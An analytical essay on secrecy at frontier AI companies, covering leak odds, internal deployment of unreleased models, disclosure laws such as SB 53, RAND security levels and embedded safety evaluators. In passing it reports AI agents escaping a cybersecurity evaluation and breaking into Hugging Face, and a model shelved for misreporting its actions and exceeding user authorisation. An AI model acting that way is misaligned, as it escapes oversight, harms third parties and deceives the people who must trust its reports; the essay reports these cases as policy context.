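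The measurements also start from the day a closed model goes on sale, so they understate how far rivals lag behind what a developer has in its own laboratory. Epoch warns that closed developers don't always release their best models.

Above all, the figures come from recent years, when the companies' security was loose. Tighter secrecy could lengthen the lag if leaks already help the followers, but it would change little if the followers mostly discover methods themselves. To find out which is true, we would need to know how the followers obtained each method, and they have no reason to disclose that.

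### What an insider knows

Shlegeris asked how far into the future he would need to see public information, including rumours, for it to be as useful to him as the private information he would get by working at a frontier developer. He estimated 2.5 months, close to the median guess of the company staff he had asked. He says he isn't very sure of this estimate and would welcome a proper survey.

The figure is easy to misuse because it concerns information that would help him make AI safer. For that purpose, he considers advances in algorithms the least important thing insiders know, but a rival developer would rank them much higher. He already hears a good deal from friends at the companies, so a laboratory in Hangzhou would probably learn more from the same job than he would. An employee also sees only some of one company's secrets.

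One reader replied that many trade secrets seem to stay hidden from public research, and that far more knowledge flows between the companies than from them to open-weight developers. If so, Sernau was right that secrets don't stay inside one American company, but wrong that outsiders get them too. Companies don't always learn each other's secrets either. Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew how to train models to reason as o1 does.

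The same reader couldn't reconcile this with the small gap between open and closed models, and suggested that distillation might matter more than Shlegeris thought, that the open models might be worse than they look, or that the secrets might not matter much. If distillation closes the gap, a developer would gain more by policing its customers than by silencing its engineers. If the open models are worse than their scores suggest, secrecy may already be working better than the gap implies. There is little point in protecting the secrets only if they don't matter much. Shlegeris leans toward this last view, but he agrees that distillation makes the followers' methods look better than they are.

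### If AI speeds up its own development

At the historical rate Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give, a four-month lead in methods is worth about as much as 1.4 times the computing power. A rival could cancel that advantage by buying more chips, if it can get them. This is one reason to doubt that a lead of a few months justifies much sacrifice.

The calculation changes if a developer's AI systems take over much of its research. Suppose these systems let the developer make ten months' worth of progress in methods each month, and a rival needs four months to build a similar system. In those four months, the developer gains 40 months' worth of progress and the rival gains four. The 36-month difference amounts to four and a half halvings of the computing power needed for a given result, so the rival would need about 23 times as much computing power as the developer.

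The tenfold speedup is an assumption. Experiments take chips and time however clever the researcher is, and easy improvements may run out. Rivals would also speed up if they could buy or copy a good enough model. If they too worked ten times faster, a four-month task would take them 12 days. The lead grows only if the leader keeps the systems that do the research to itself.

Shlegeris expects competition to push developers to release models quickly for now, but thinks a company confident of being well ahead would feel less pressure to release anything. If such a company released and published nothing, rivals would have no new product to distil and no demonstration of what was possible. They would have to discover the methods themselves or steal them, and theft would be worth much more than it is today. On the same assumptions, an engineer who left with the code after four months would take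 with them more than three years' worth of research at today's speed.

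## Hiding what a model can do

A developer can keep secret how it built a model, what the model can do, or both. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described the model's capabilities and limitations but left out its size, design, computing power, data and training method, citing safety and the "competitive landscape".

Once a model is on sale, any customer can find out what it does. A developer that wants to conceal a capability for long therefore has to restrict the model to internal deployment, using it only within the company while the public cannot yet use it. That would also help protect its methods, since rivals would have no product to distil and no proof of what was possible. Kissinger was referring to secrecy about capabilities when he called the other side's ignorance a weapon.

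### Why companies usually tell

Developers usually want to publicise what their models can do. Customers want to know what they are paying for, investors want signs that their money is producing results, and good researchers prefer to work where the best models are. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and lists its scores on many tests.

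The same incentives encourage companies to choose flattering comparisons. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, it claimed that Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on a test of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered only 113.

Competition also affects how soon companies reveal what their models can do. Shlegeris thinks OpenAI was able to wait seven months to release GPT-4 because it was far ahead, and that it probably couldn't wait that long with a leading model now.

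### How long the public has waited

The table shows when people inside and outside the companies learned about five models.

| Model | Known inside the company | Public learned what it could do | Public could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | March 2023 | March 2023 |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | By July 2025 | July 2025 | Not for several months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | By 24 February 2026 | 26 March (leaked draft), 7 April (test results) | No general release |
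| GPT-6 Astra | By 7 August 2026 | 7 August (warning), 3 September (launch) | From September 2026 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | By 28 September 2026 | 28 September | Release cancelled |

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August and launched it seven months later. It spent that time testing and improving the model, so its staff did not have the finished product in August. OpenAI kept o1 secret for even longer, about ten months by Shlegeris's estimate.

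According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, staff began using an early version on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. Anthropic published its test results on 7 April, six weeks later, though Shlegeris calls the interval one month. Some staff knew of the model's strength a little earlier, because signs of it had appeared during training.

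Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners, for defensive cybersecurity work. It had never published a system card for a model without making the model generally available. In June it released a newer model in two configurations, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Anthropic, 2026). The public therefore waited about two months for a successor to the withheld model.

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school mathematicians. The company didn't expect to release anything that good at mathematics for several months, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's experimental model achieved gold at the International Math Olympiad*. Willison (2025) reposted a statement from inside OpenAI that staff at a frontier developer usually know what the best models can do months before anyone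 else, but that this result had surprised many of OpenAI's own researchers. Similarly, OpenAI says that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, had already helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics by the time it went on sale.

OpenAI also warned about a model's possible dangers before releasing it. On 7 August 2026, it said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It launched the model four weeks later.

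The public learned about GPT-6.1 Astra from The Wall Street Journal, which reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the model after planning to release it in October. In internal tests, the model had been less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and had gone beyond what users had authorised. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Since Jain spoke on the record, the company seems to have disclosed this itself rather than had it leaked.

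The tests had also found that the model was better at finishing complex tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will keep using its base model for later versions of GPT-6. But outsiders can't test an unreleased model, so they have to rely on OpenAI's description of it.

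The table has the same bias as Grimes's three scandals, because it can include only models the public eventually heard about. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that an unreleased model, which OpenAI has not publicly named, played a key role and that OpenAI has since deactivated it. Outsiders might never have known the model existed without the break-in.

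### How Mythos became public

The Mythos leak came from an unchanged software setting and required no disloyal employee. Anthropic publishes its blog with an ordinary content management system, which made every uploaded file public unless somebody changed that setting. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, reported that close to 3,000 files had been left public, including a draft blog post announcing Claude Mythos. Two security researchers found the files separately. Anthropic, which blamed "human error", closed public access to them after Fortune alerted it on 26 March.

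The draft said that Anthropic had finished training the model and that the model was far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities. It warned of a coming wave of models that could exploit software flaws much faster than defenders could fix them, and described the plan to give defenders access first. Anthropic then confirmed that it was testing the model with a few customers and called it "the most capable we've built to date".

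Rivals learned that the model was larger than Anthropic's previous best and expensive to run, but little else about how to build one. Anthropic had written the post for publication, and it published far more detail 12 days later. The company therefore lost some control over timing but not much secrecy. A similar accident could matter more to a developer that meant to keep its model hidden for a year.

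A more serious report came on 21 April, when Bloomberg wrote that members of a private group on Discord, a chat service, had been using Mythos Preview since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. According to The Next Web, they apparently guessed the model's web address from the way Anthropic had named others. Fortune (2026) adds that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group used information hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

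The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, so the report is probably accurate. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a claim of access through a supplier's systems, and said it had no evidence that its own systems were affected. The group reportedly hadn't used the model for cyberattacks. Nothing suggests that the group obtained the weights, but its members could see what the model could do.

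Anthropic had given about 40 companies and institutions access to the model, according to Tech Brew (2026). The Discord group got it before the US government's cybersecurity agency did, according to the article's headline. So the people who could expose the model included contractors and the partners' staff, whom Anthropic doesn't employ.

### Why a hidden gap could grow

Delaney and Acharya (2025) argue in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that the best internal models could move further ahead of the public ones. A developer can both sell a model that does the work of engineers and researchers and use it to build the next model, but selling it gives competitors the same tool. The better the model is at research, the more it helps those competitors, until the developer may do better by keeping it to itself. Delaney and Acharya note that Google's engineers already had a coding assistant, trained on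 the company's own data, that outsiders couldn't use.

Delaney and Acharya think some important systems may never be released. They worry that policymakers would then know least about the most dangerous models, which thieves would also most want to steal. A country that steals a model only after its release remains months behind, so it has to steal an internal model to reach the frontier. They write that in July 2025 a staff member at the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models.

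Their opening example, the olympiad model, supports only part of this argument. OpenAI withheld the model but announced what it could do, so rivals knew what to aim for even though they couldn't use the model. A developer trying to protect a research lead would have to hide both the model and its capability.

So far, the release of GPT-6.2 Astra counts against Delaney and Acharya's forecast. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that it is the first public model OpenAI has rated "high" for self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. Delaney and Acharya would expect a developer to keep such a model to itself, but OpenAI sold it to ordinary subscribers and charged developers 20% less than for GPT-6 Astra.

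But OpenAI had a close competitor, and the argument is strongest for a developer that is well ahead. Such a company could pay for its research by selling older models while using the best one itself. OpenAI could also have launched GPT-6.2 Astra while keeping a better model unreleased.

A developer could reveal less about a model and still earn money from it by selling finished applications built on it. Shlegeris expects companies to sell more of these, such as research assistants and programming tools, in which customers can't quite tell what the underlying model is doing.

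Delaney and Acharya see some benefit in delaying a release, because it gives society time to prepare. Security firms, for example, could use a new model to find and fix flaws before attackers get a similar one. This was the purpose of Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview. It relied on telling defenders what was coming, so it supports releasing models slowly rather than hiding what they can do.

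### Who has to be told

Some laws and institutions require or encourage disclosure, but they often send the information to officials instead of the public.

| Arrangement | What the developer discloses | Who learns it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, released models | Summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk | The public, apart from redactions |
| SB 53, internal use | Similar summaries, normally every three months | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
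| SB 53, critical safety incidents | A short description, normally within 15 days | The same office; from 2027 the public gets anonymised totals |
| EU AI Act | Documentation of general-purpose models | Mainly regulators |
| Government testing institutes | The model itself, for testing | The institute, and the public if somebody publishes the results |

SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier developers (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a report when they make a model available to others, but not when they share it with an outside company mainly for testing. A developer therefore doesn't have to publish a report on a model it never releases.

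The developer sends its summaries about internal use to the Office of Emergency Services, which must limit access to staff who need to see them. The summaries are exempt from California's public-records law. The developer can also propose a different reasonable schedule for sending them. Even on the standard schedule, a summary could easily have arrived after Anthropic had published its results for Mythos Preview.

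These summaries cover risk, not capability. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime without real human oversight, or escaping control. If a model tripled the speed of its developer's research, that fact would be an extremely valuable secret, and the developer would have to mention it only where it bore on one of those dangers.

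The incident rule doesn't require a developer to report that someone accessed or stole its weights unless this leads to injury or death. Published reports may leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, as long as the developer describes what it removed and why. A developer may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it may stay silent about many capabilities. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is little for companies of this size. The law also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, so a secret federal project might be exempt even from the confidential reports.

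The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) contrasts SB 53's public reports with the EU's AI Act, under which similar disclosures go directly to regulators. The EU's rules go further than SB 53 on methods, because regulators can demand documents on how a company designed, trained and tested a general-purpose model, though they must protect the company's trade secrets. The rules mostly concern models that companies put on the European market, so they may not cover a model that an American developer uses only in its own laboratory.

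Government institutes can learn more by testing a model than by reading a summary. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside groups, including government organisations, to test for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. OpenAI published some findings from tests by the UK's AISI in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

CAISI's tests are voluntary and normally take place shortly before a release, so they don't help with models that developers never plan to release. Delaney and Acharya therefore want the US government to require developers to share information about their most capable internal models, and they want CAISI to start testing earlier. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could also help assess these models.

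### What employees may reveal

SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports and send employees who report a concern monthly updates on the company's response.

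SB 53's whistleblower protection doesn't cover most researchers, although an older California law protects any employee who reports a violation. SB 53 also doesn't protect employees who tell a journalist, and the public-records law exempts reports to officials from disclosure. An employee can therefore warn the government about a hidden model without the public or any rival finding out.

### Staff numbers and incentives

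So far, how long a model stays secret has depended more on the company's incentives than on how many people worked on it. According to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, only three people at OpenAI started work on the olympiad model, a few months before the contest. The result surprised many of their colleagues, so OpenAI could probably have kept it quiet for a while, but it wanted people to know. GPT-4 stayed secret for much longer, although many more people presumably worked on it. As far as the public record shows, none of the five models in the table became known because an employee talked without permission, though word of an early version of o1 did reach the press in November 2023, under the name Q*.

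The number of people would matter more if a developer hid a strong model for a long time. A company can restrict a training method to a few dozen staff, but everyone who uses a model sees what it can do. If 5,000 people used a hidden model for six months, the repaired version of Grimes's formula gives a 46% chance of a leak at the higher of his two rates and 1% at the lower.

The higher rate may be the better guide here, because an employee who believes the company is secretly using a dangerous model has a moral reason to speak out, as Grimes's whistleblowers did.

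The developer could reduce this risk by having AI agents do most of the research under the supervision of a few dozen people. Even at the higher rate, the chance of a leak among 50 people over six months is less than 1%. The few officials in Sacramento who read the quarterly summaries might then be the only people outside the company to hear of the model, and they would depend on the developer's own assessment of how dangerous it was.

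## What stricter secrecy would require and cost

A company that wanted to protect its AI methods the way a weapons laboratory protects its designs would have to change how its researchers work, travel and talk to each other. A July 2026 RAND study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describes those changes most fully. It draws on a May 2025 workshop in San Francisco with 20 experts, half in person and half by correspondence, and on longer interviews with eight experts.

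The study sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they can spend on one operation. It then describes five levels of security, one for each class.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and industrial spies | 10 | Months | $1 million |
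| 4 | Leading intelligence agencies, in routine operations | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

Level 3 also covers threats from a company's own employees. They have far less money than a criminal syndicate, but they are already inside the company, and RAND's researchers think defending against either requires a similar investment.

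### A researcher's life at each level

At level 1, a researcher who finds a better way to choose training data works much as she would at any technology company, on a computer that her employer monitors for intrusions. At level 2, she tells only the teams that need the method, and she attends security training. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many developers may already do most of this.

At level 3 the company puts her method in a formal compartment with a code name, an access list and its own confidentiality agreement. She can't work on it on her own laptop or copy it to a memory stick. Software tracks her usual activity and alerts the security team if she opens files she has never needed.

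At level 4, an AI engineer leaves her phone outside the secure area, and guards may check her bag when she goes home. Nobody can open the most sensitive material alone. She needs approval for trips abroad and has to report relationships that might expose her to pressure. The company reviews her publications and requires people in powerful roles to take holidays, so that a stand-in can notice anything odd.

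Level 5 resembles wartime Los Alamos. Only people cleared by a single country's government may see the most sensitive methods, which would normally exclude foreign nationals. The researcher stays in one compartment and never works on the method from home or mentions it outside approved rooms. The company can forbid her to travel and may require her to live on site or next door.

A company can't lock its methods in one place as it can its weights, so the main defence in this scheme is dividing knowledge into compartments. A spy who gets in should then learn only part of what the company knows. But secure buildings and government clearances can take years to arrange, so a company that might need level 5 has to start preparing long before it is sure it will need it.

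### What the experts could and couldn't settle

The experts considered people the chief threat, including employees who accidentally give something away in a conversation or a conference talk. They also thought that even the weakest attackers could exploit careless passwords, badly configured systems and former employees, since such attacks depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

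The experts with a background in intelligence mostly thought that expensive physical protection, such as soundproof rooms and shielded buildings, was essential against states, while some cybersecurity specialists doubted it was worth the money. The experts also argued over measures that would slow research. Supporters generally admitted that these measures had serious drawbacks and critics generally admitted that they worked, so the two sides disagreed about whether the secrets were valuable enough to justify the drawbacks.

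The panel was poorly qualified to answer that, since only one of its 20 experts specialised in AI research and one in AI safety, while three specialised in human espionage. The researchers scored how feasible each kind of attack was and how well the defences would work, then adjusted the levels where the two didn't match. Nobody tested the result by trying to steal from a company at each level. The study also takes no position on which methods deserve protection, so a company can use it to learn what level 4 involves but not to decide whether to adopt it.

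### What companies do now

AI companies have tightened security since Aschenbrenner complained about it in 2024. That June, Google and OpenAI were already screening staff and applicants more strictly because they feared Chinese espionage, according to a Financial Times report that the Russian newspaper Vedomosti relayed in *FT* (2024). A year later, OpenAI had installed fingerprint scanners and begun what it called "information tenting", limiting who could learn about new algorithms and where they could discuss them. Wilkins adds in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* that the company blocked its computers' outside connections unless somebody approved them.

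OpenAI also trains its staff to expect spies. Mint describes a scenario in which a stranger with a child befriends an employee at a playground and asks about work. The company tells staff not to wear its logo outside the office, to shield their screens on public transport, and to wipe whiteboards in case spies have recruited the cleaners. Employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings.

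The newsletter attacksurfaceai, in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts frontier companies at roughly RAND's level 3, which isn't designed to stop states. This is a commentator's estimate, and a company can be stronger in some respects than others. For instance, RAND classes fingerprint scanners as a level 4 method, but they don't keep out an employee who is allowed in the building.

The recorder found at OpenAI in September tested these defences. Reuters' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says* reports that investigators allege the engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, had spent about a month using an AI agent to look up meeting-room calendars. OpenAI says it used its own models to identify the person responsible and has no sign that he improperly accessed weights or source code. If the charges are true, the company missed weeks of preparation but caught him soon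 after he acted.

### Slower research

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that the level 5 limit of one compartment per person would be especially hard on AI researchers because they often combine findings from several areas. For example, a new model design may work only with a different learning rule. If only people in another compartment know that rule, the designers may drop a good idea without knowing why it failed. Oppenheimer made much the same objection to Groves.

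Aschenbrenner replies in Situational Awareness that a 10% slowdown might hurt a company whose competitors were careless, but if every American developer accepted it, the country would keep an advantage it would otherwise lose to theft. He also expects the government to demand strict security eventually, and thinks companies that start early will lose less time than those that have to do everything at once.

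He assumes that America would keep 90% of its pace of progress as an advantage with secrecy and none without it. This overstates the benefit of secrecy because it assumes that rivals would otherwise steal everything immediately. A fairer comparison assumes that a rival copies whatever the leader does d months later, so the leader's advantage is its speed multiplied by d. If security cuts the leader's speed to 90%, the advantage grows only if d rises by more than 11%, because 1/0.9 is about 1.11. Lengthening a four-month delay to four and a half months would be enough. But if security halves the leader's speed, the delay has to more than double for the advantage to grow.

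If a rival copies nothing, slowing down to protect secrets only sets the leader back. A leader working at 90% speed loses 1.2 months of progress a year, however well it keeps its secrets. Modest measures are therefore probably worthwhile if leaks help rivals at all, but the strictest ones could leave the leader worse off even if they stopped every leak.

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's earlier study of weight security, thinks critics exaggerate how many people the restrictions would burden. He told AI Frontiers (*Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, 2025) that the strictest rules would apply only to small groups, because most work at a developer doesn't require direct access to the full model's weights. This is a good argument for weights but a weaker one for methods. In the 2026 study, Nevo and his co-authors expect a sharper conflict between security and productivity when protecting methods,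 because the restrictions have to cover people's conversations as well as their files.

### Losing foreign staff

Requiring clearances from a single country would exclude many of the people who now do the research. AI Frontiers cites an estimate that nearly half of top-tier AI researchers come from China. The estimate is based on where researchers earned their first degree, so it includes some who have since become Americans, and it doesn't count any company's staff. But according to Mint, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ many foreign nationals.

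Before June's executive order on AI, Trump administration officials floated a ban on foreign employees using frontier models at American companies, but dropped it after the industry objected. In *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026, reprinted by Homeland Security Newswire), Khawam and Schnabel argue for vetting people according to risk, so that companies can keep recruiting abroad. They cite a presidential memorandum from early June that lists "assisting with personnel vetting" among the services agencies may offer to willing AI companies. A week later, the Commerce Department sent the letter that cut off Anthropic's own foreign staff, so companies had reason to wonder which policy the government would follow.

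In January 2026, eleven senators argued that no vetting was good enough and asked the Department of Energy to ban Chinese citizens from its national laboratories, according to ANI's *US senators urge ban on Chinese citizens at national labs*. They said that Chinese law obliges citizens to help their country's intelligence services, the Chinese government intimidates people abroad, and the department can't properly check so many applicants. About 3,200 Chinese nationals had received permission to work at the laboratories in the 2024 fiscal year. Moving AI research into a government laboratory wouldn't by itself settle who may work on it.

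The senators have a point about pressure, because a government can threaten an employee's relatives even if the employee isn't loyal to it. But nationality is a poor guide to who will leak. Three of the four known Soviet spies at Los Alamos were Americans. The export rules on sharing technology with foreigners would not have applied to Alfozan, a Saudi citizen, because he has been a permanent resident of the United States since 2020.

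Clearances have a mixed record too, since Snowden had one. Anne Neuberger, the NSA's chief risk officer after his disclosures, told AI Frontiers that the agency had to accept that trusted insiders could be a threat. The NSA began to require two authorised people to approve risky tasks and monitored everyone for unusual behaviour. A company could adopt both measures without excluding anyone, whatever their nationality.

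Like export controls, a ban could also send researchers and their know-how to foreign competitors. Vetting carries less of that risk, but a standard government background check can take months or even years. By then, a rival may have discovered the method the applicant was hired to improve.

### Outside scrutiny and safety research

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a company's models are safe. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company and can examine how it builds and uses its models. The argument for admitting them is that testing a finished model reveals too little. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to get test results that reveal much about how a model behaves in other settings.

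An embedded evaluator may need to see across several compartments, which is what compartments are supposed to prevent. OpenAI and Anthropic worried that evaluators would take their secrets to competitors, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Reuters' sources said that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators published, although their leaders had promised editorial independence. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information.

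Later that month Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, roughly the access its own risk teams have. The UA.News article *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that they got company laptops and office space. Anthropic gave up the right to block their publications but can ask them to remove a few kinds of information, including details of a model's architecture. METR may tell readers when it has removed something and whether it thought the request was justified.

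OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending a team of six for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unflattering. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

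These agreements are meant to keep a company's methods secret while letting the public read findings about risk. This works well for some questions. An evaluator can report that a model lied in tests without explaining how the company trained it. But Apollo will also assess the claim that training gave the model no incentive to subvert its developers. The evidence for that is in the training data and the rewards, which are among the things rivals would most like to see. Apollo can publish its conclusion, but readers may have to take some of the reasons on trust.

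The evaluators seem to pose a modest risk to secrecy. On Grimes's model, adding six people to a group of 50 would raise the chance of a leak by about 12%, if they were as reliable as the staff. They may see more than most employees, but they stay for a limited time, and their organisations would probably lose all access if one of them leaked. But METR now works with both companies, so each has to rely on it not to pass its secrets to the other.

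The choice of evaluators creates another conflict, because a business partner may be easier to trust with secrets but less likely to publish bad news. Anthropic's first evaluator was Accenture, a consulting company with which it already runs a joint business group. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic is paying for the work, and that a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter against assessors with significant commercial ties to the companies they assess.

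Strict rules can also affect a company's own safety researchers. In October OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for mishandling sensitive information. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that advanced models can still be monitored, and the three said he had carefully removed sensitive details from what he shared.

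OpenAI replied that it had not fired the three safety researchers for raising concerns, and that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what their letter described. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints the statement in full. Since OpenAI hasn't said what information was involved, outsiders can't tell who is right. Even if OpenAI is right, colleagues who don't know what they were forbidden to share may now share less with outside safety researchers than the rules allow.

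State control could restrict scrutiny further. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from British testers until it had taken steps to secure American systems, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The alternative is the government's own testers, who may not be independent. Associated Press' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the Commerce Department's AI centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

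### Rivals who assume the worst

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr thought secrecy could make a dangerous weapon more dangerous. In 1939 he told colleagues that secrecy must never enter physics. In 1944, while advising the bomb project, he urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, without sharing the design. He feared that if the Soviets discovered that their allies had hidden such a weapon, they would assume hostile intentions and start an arms race. Both leaders rejected his proposal.

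Bohr's critics can reply that Stalin already knew about the project and would probably have built a bomb whatever anyone told him. Openness can also help the wrong government. Aschenbrenner says the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite could slow neutrons in a reactor. Walther Bothe, a German physicist, got the measurement wrong in 1941, and Germany relied on scarce heavy water instead of graphite. Aschenbrenner believes this doomed the German project. Some historians doubt that, because German officials had learned that purer graphite might work but thought it too expensive.

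Bohr's argument applies more to hiding what AI can do than to hiding how to build it. If China knows roughly how capable American models are, an undisclosed training method gives it little new reason for alarm. A closed government project would be more worrying, because Chinese officials would have to guess at its results and might prepare for the worst case. A government could reduce that danger by disclosing capabilities and safety measures while keeping the methods secret, but a rival might not believe the disclosures.

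### Three ways to organise secrecy

Leaving security to the companies would disrupt them least. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think companies could probably reach level 3 while keeping a recognisable corporate structure, since defence contractors already work in a similar way. Aschenbrenner, who wants much stricter security, agrees that private companies could probably resist ordinary economic espionage. But each company pays for its own security while a careless competitor gains ground. Another RAND study, on how the government should promote security at private developers, weighs competitive pressure against the companies' voluntary commitments.

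Under a middle arrangement, companies would keep running the research and the state would help protect it. June's presidential memorandum is a step toward this: it directs the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to work with willing companies. Intelligence agencies may know about a foreign spy whom no private background check would find. But participation is voluntary, and a method that several companies share can leak from the least careful of them.

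Government vetting also creates a risk, because it collects records of people's debts, affairs and foreign relatives in one place, and a spy who stole them would know whom to blackmail. Aschenbrenner's list of past espionage successes includes the theft of 22 million security-clearance files from the US government.

The strictest option is a government project. Aschenbrenner wants researchers to work in sealed rooms under constant monitoring, with "substantially reduced freedoms to leave". AI Frontiers describes fortified data centres with no outside connection, built from components that investigators have checked for tampering. A single project would draw on the state's authority and experience, and would end the competition that puts careful companies at a disadvantage.

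Dean Ball, then a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, doubted that enough people would come. He told AI Frontiers that if you ask top engineers to live in rural North Dakota, "they're going to go work at a startup". Nevo's answer is that only small groups would face the strictest rules. That may reassure most staff, but those groups would include the people competitors most want to hire. The government could pay them more or ban private companies from doing similar work, but a ban would be a far bigger step than better security and wouldn't apply in China.

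A secret project would also have to decide who could use its models. Nevo says there is no reliable way to ensure that nobody can extract sensitive information from a model connected to the internet. A project that wanted the best protection would therefore have to give up selling its models to the public and lose the revenue that helps private developers pay for their next models.

### Could any of them stop a leading state?

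The investor Marc Andreessen assumed in 2024, without giving evidence, that China had already penetrated every American AI company and was downloading their research nightly. But even RAND's researchers are cautious about what their highest security level can achieve. They say levels 1 to 4 can "likely" stop the corresponding attackers, but only that level 5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. The $1 billion they allow for such an operation is small compared with the value of the target. Mint reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were each expected to seek valuations above $1 trillion.

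Aschenbrenner replies that security has to match only the effort a rival actually makes. In 2024, he thought China's leaders didn't yet take AGI seriously enough to use their most extreme methods. Nobody outside China can be sure that is still true, and a company that waits for proof that it isn't will be years late in building the facilities it needs.

Strong security can be useful even if a state can defeat it. By RAND's definitions, the leading states can run more than 100 operations a year of the kind that level 4 should stop, but only a handful of the kind that level 5 is meant to stop. A company at level 4 would therefore force even the best intelligence service to choose its targets. If the company kept its methods in separate compartments, one successful operation would yield only some of them. Operations at the top of the scale also take years, and by then a rival may have discovered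 the stolen method for itself. The exception is a spy who gets a job in the right compartment and stays there, who can pass on each new method as it appears.
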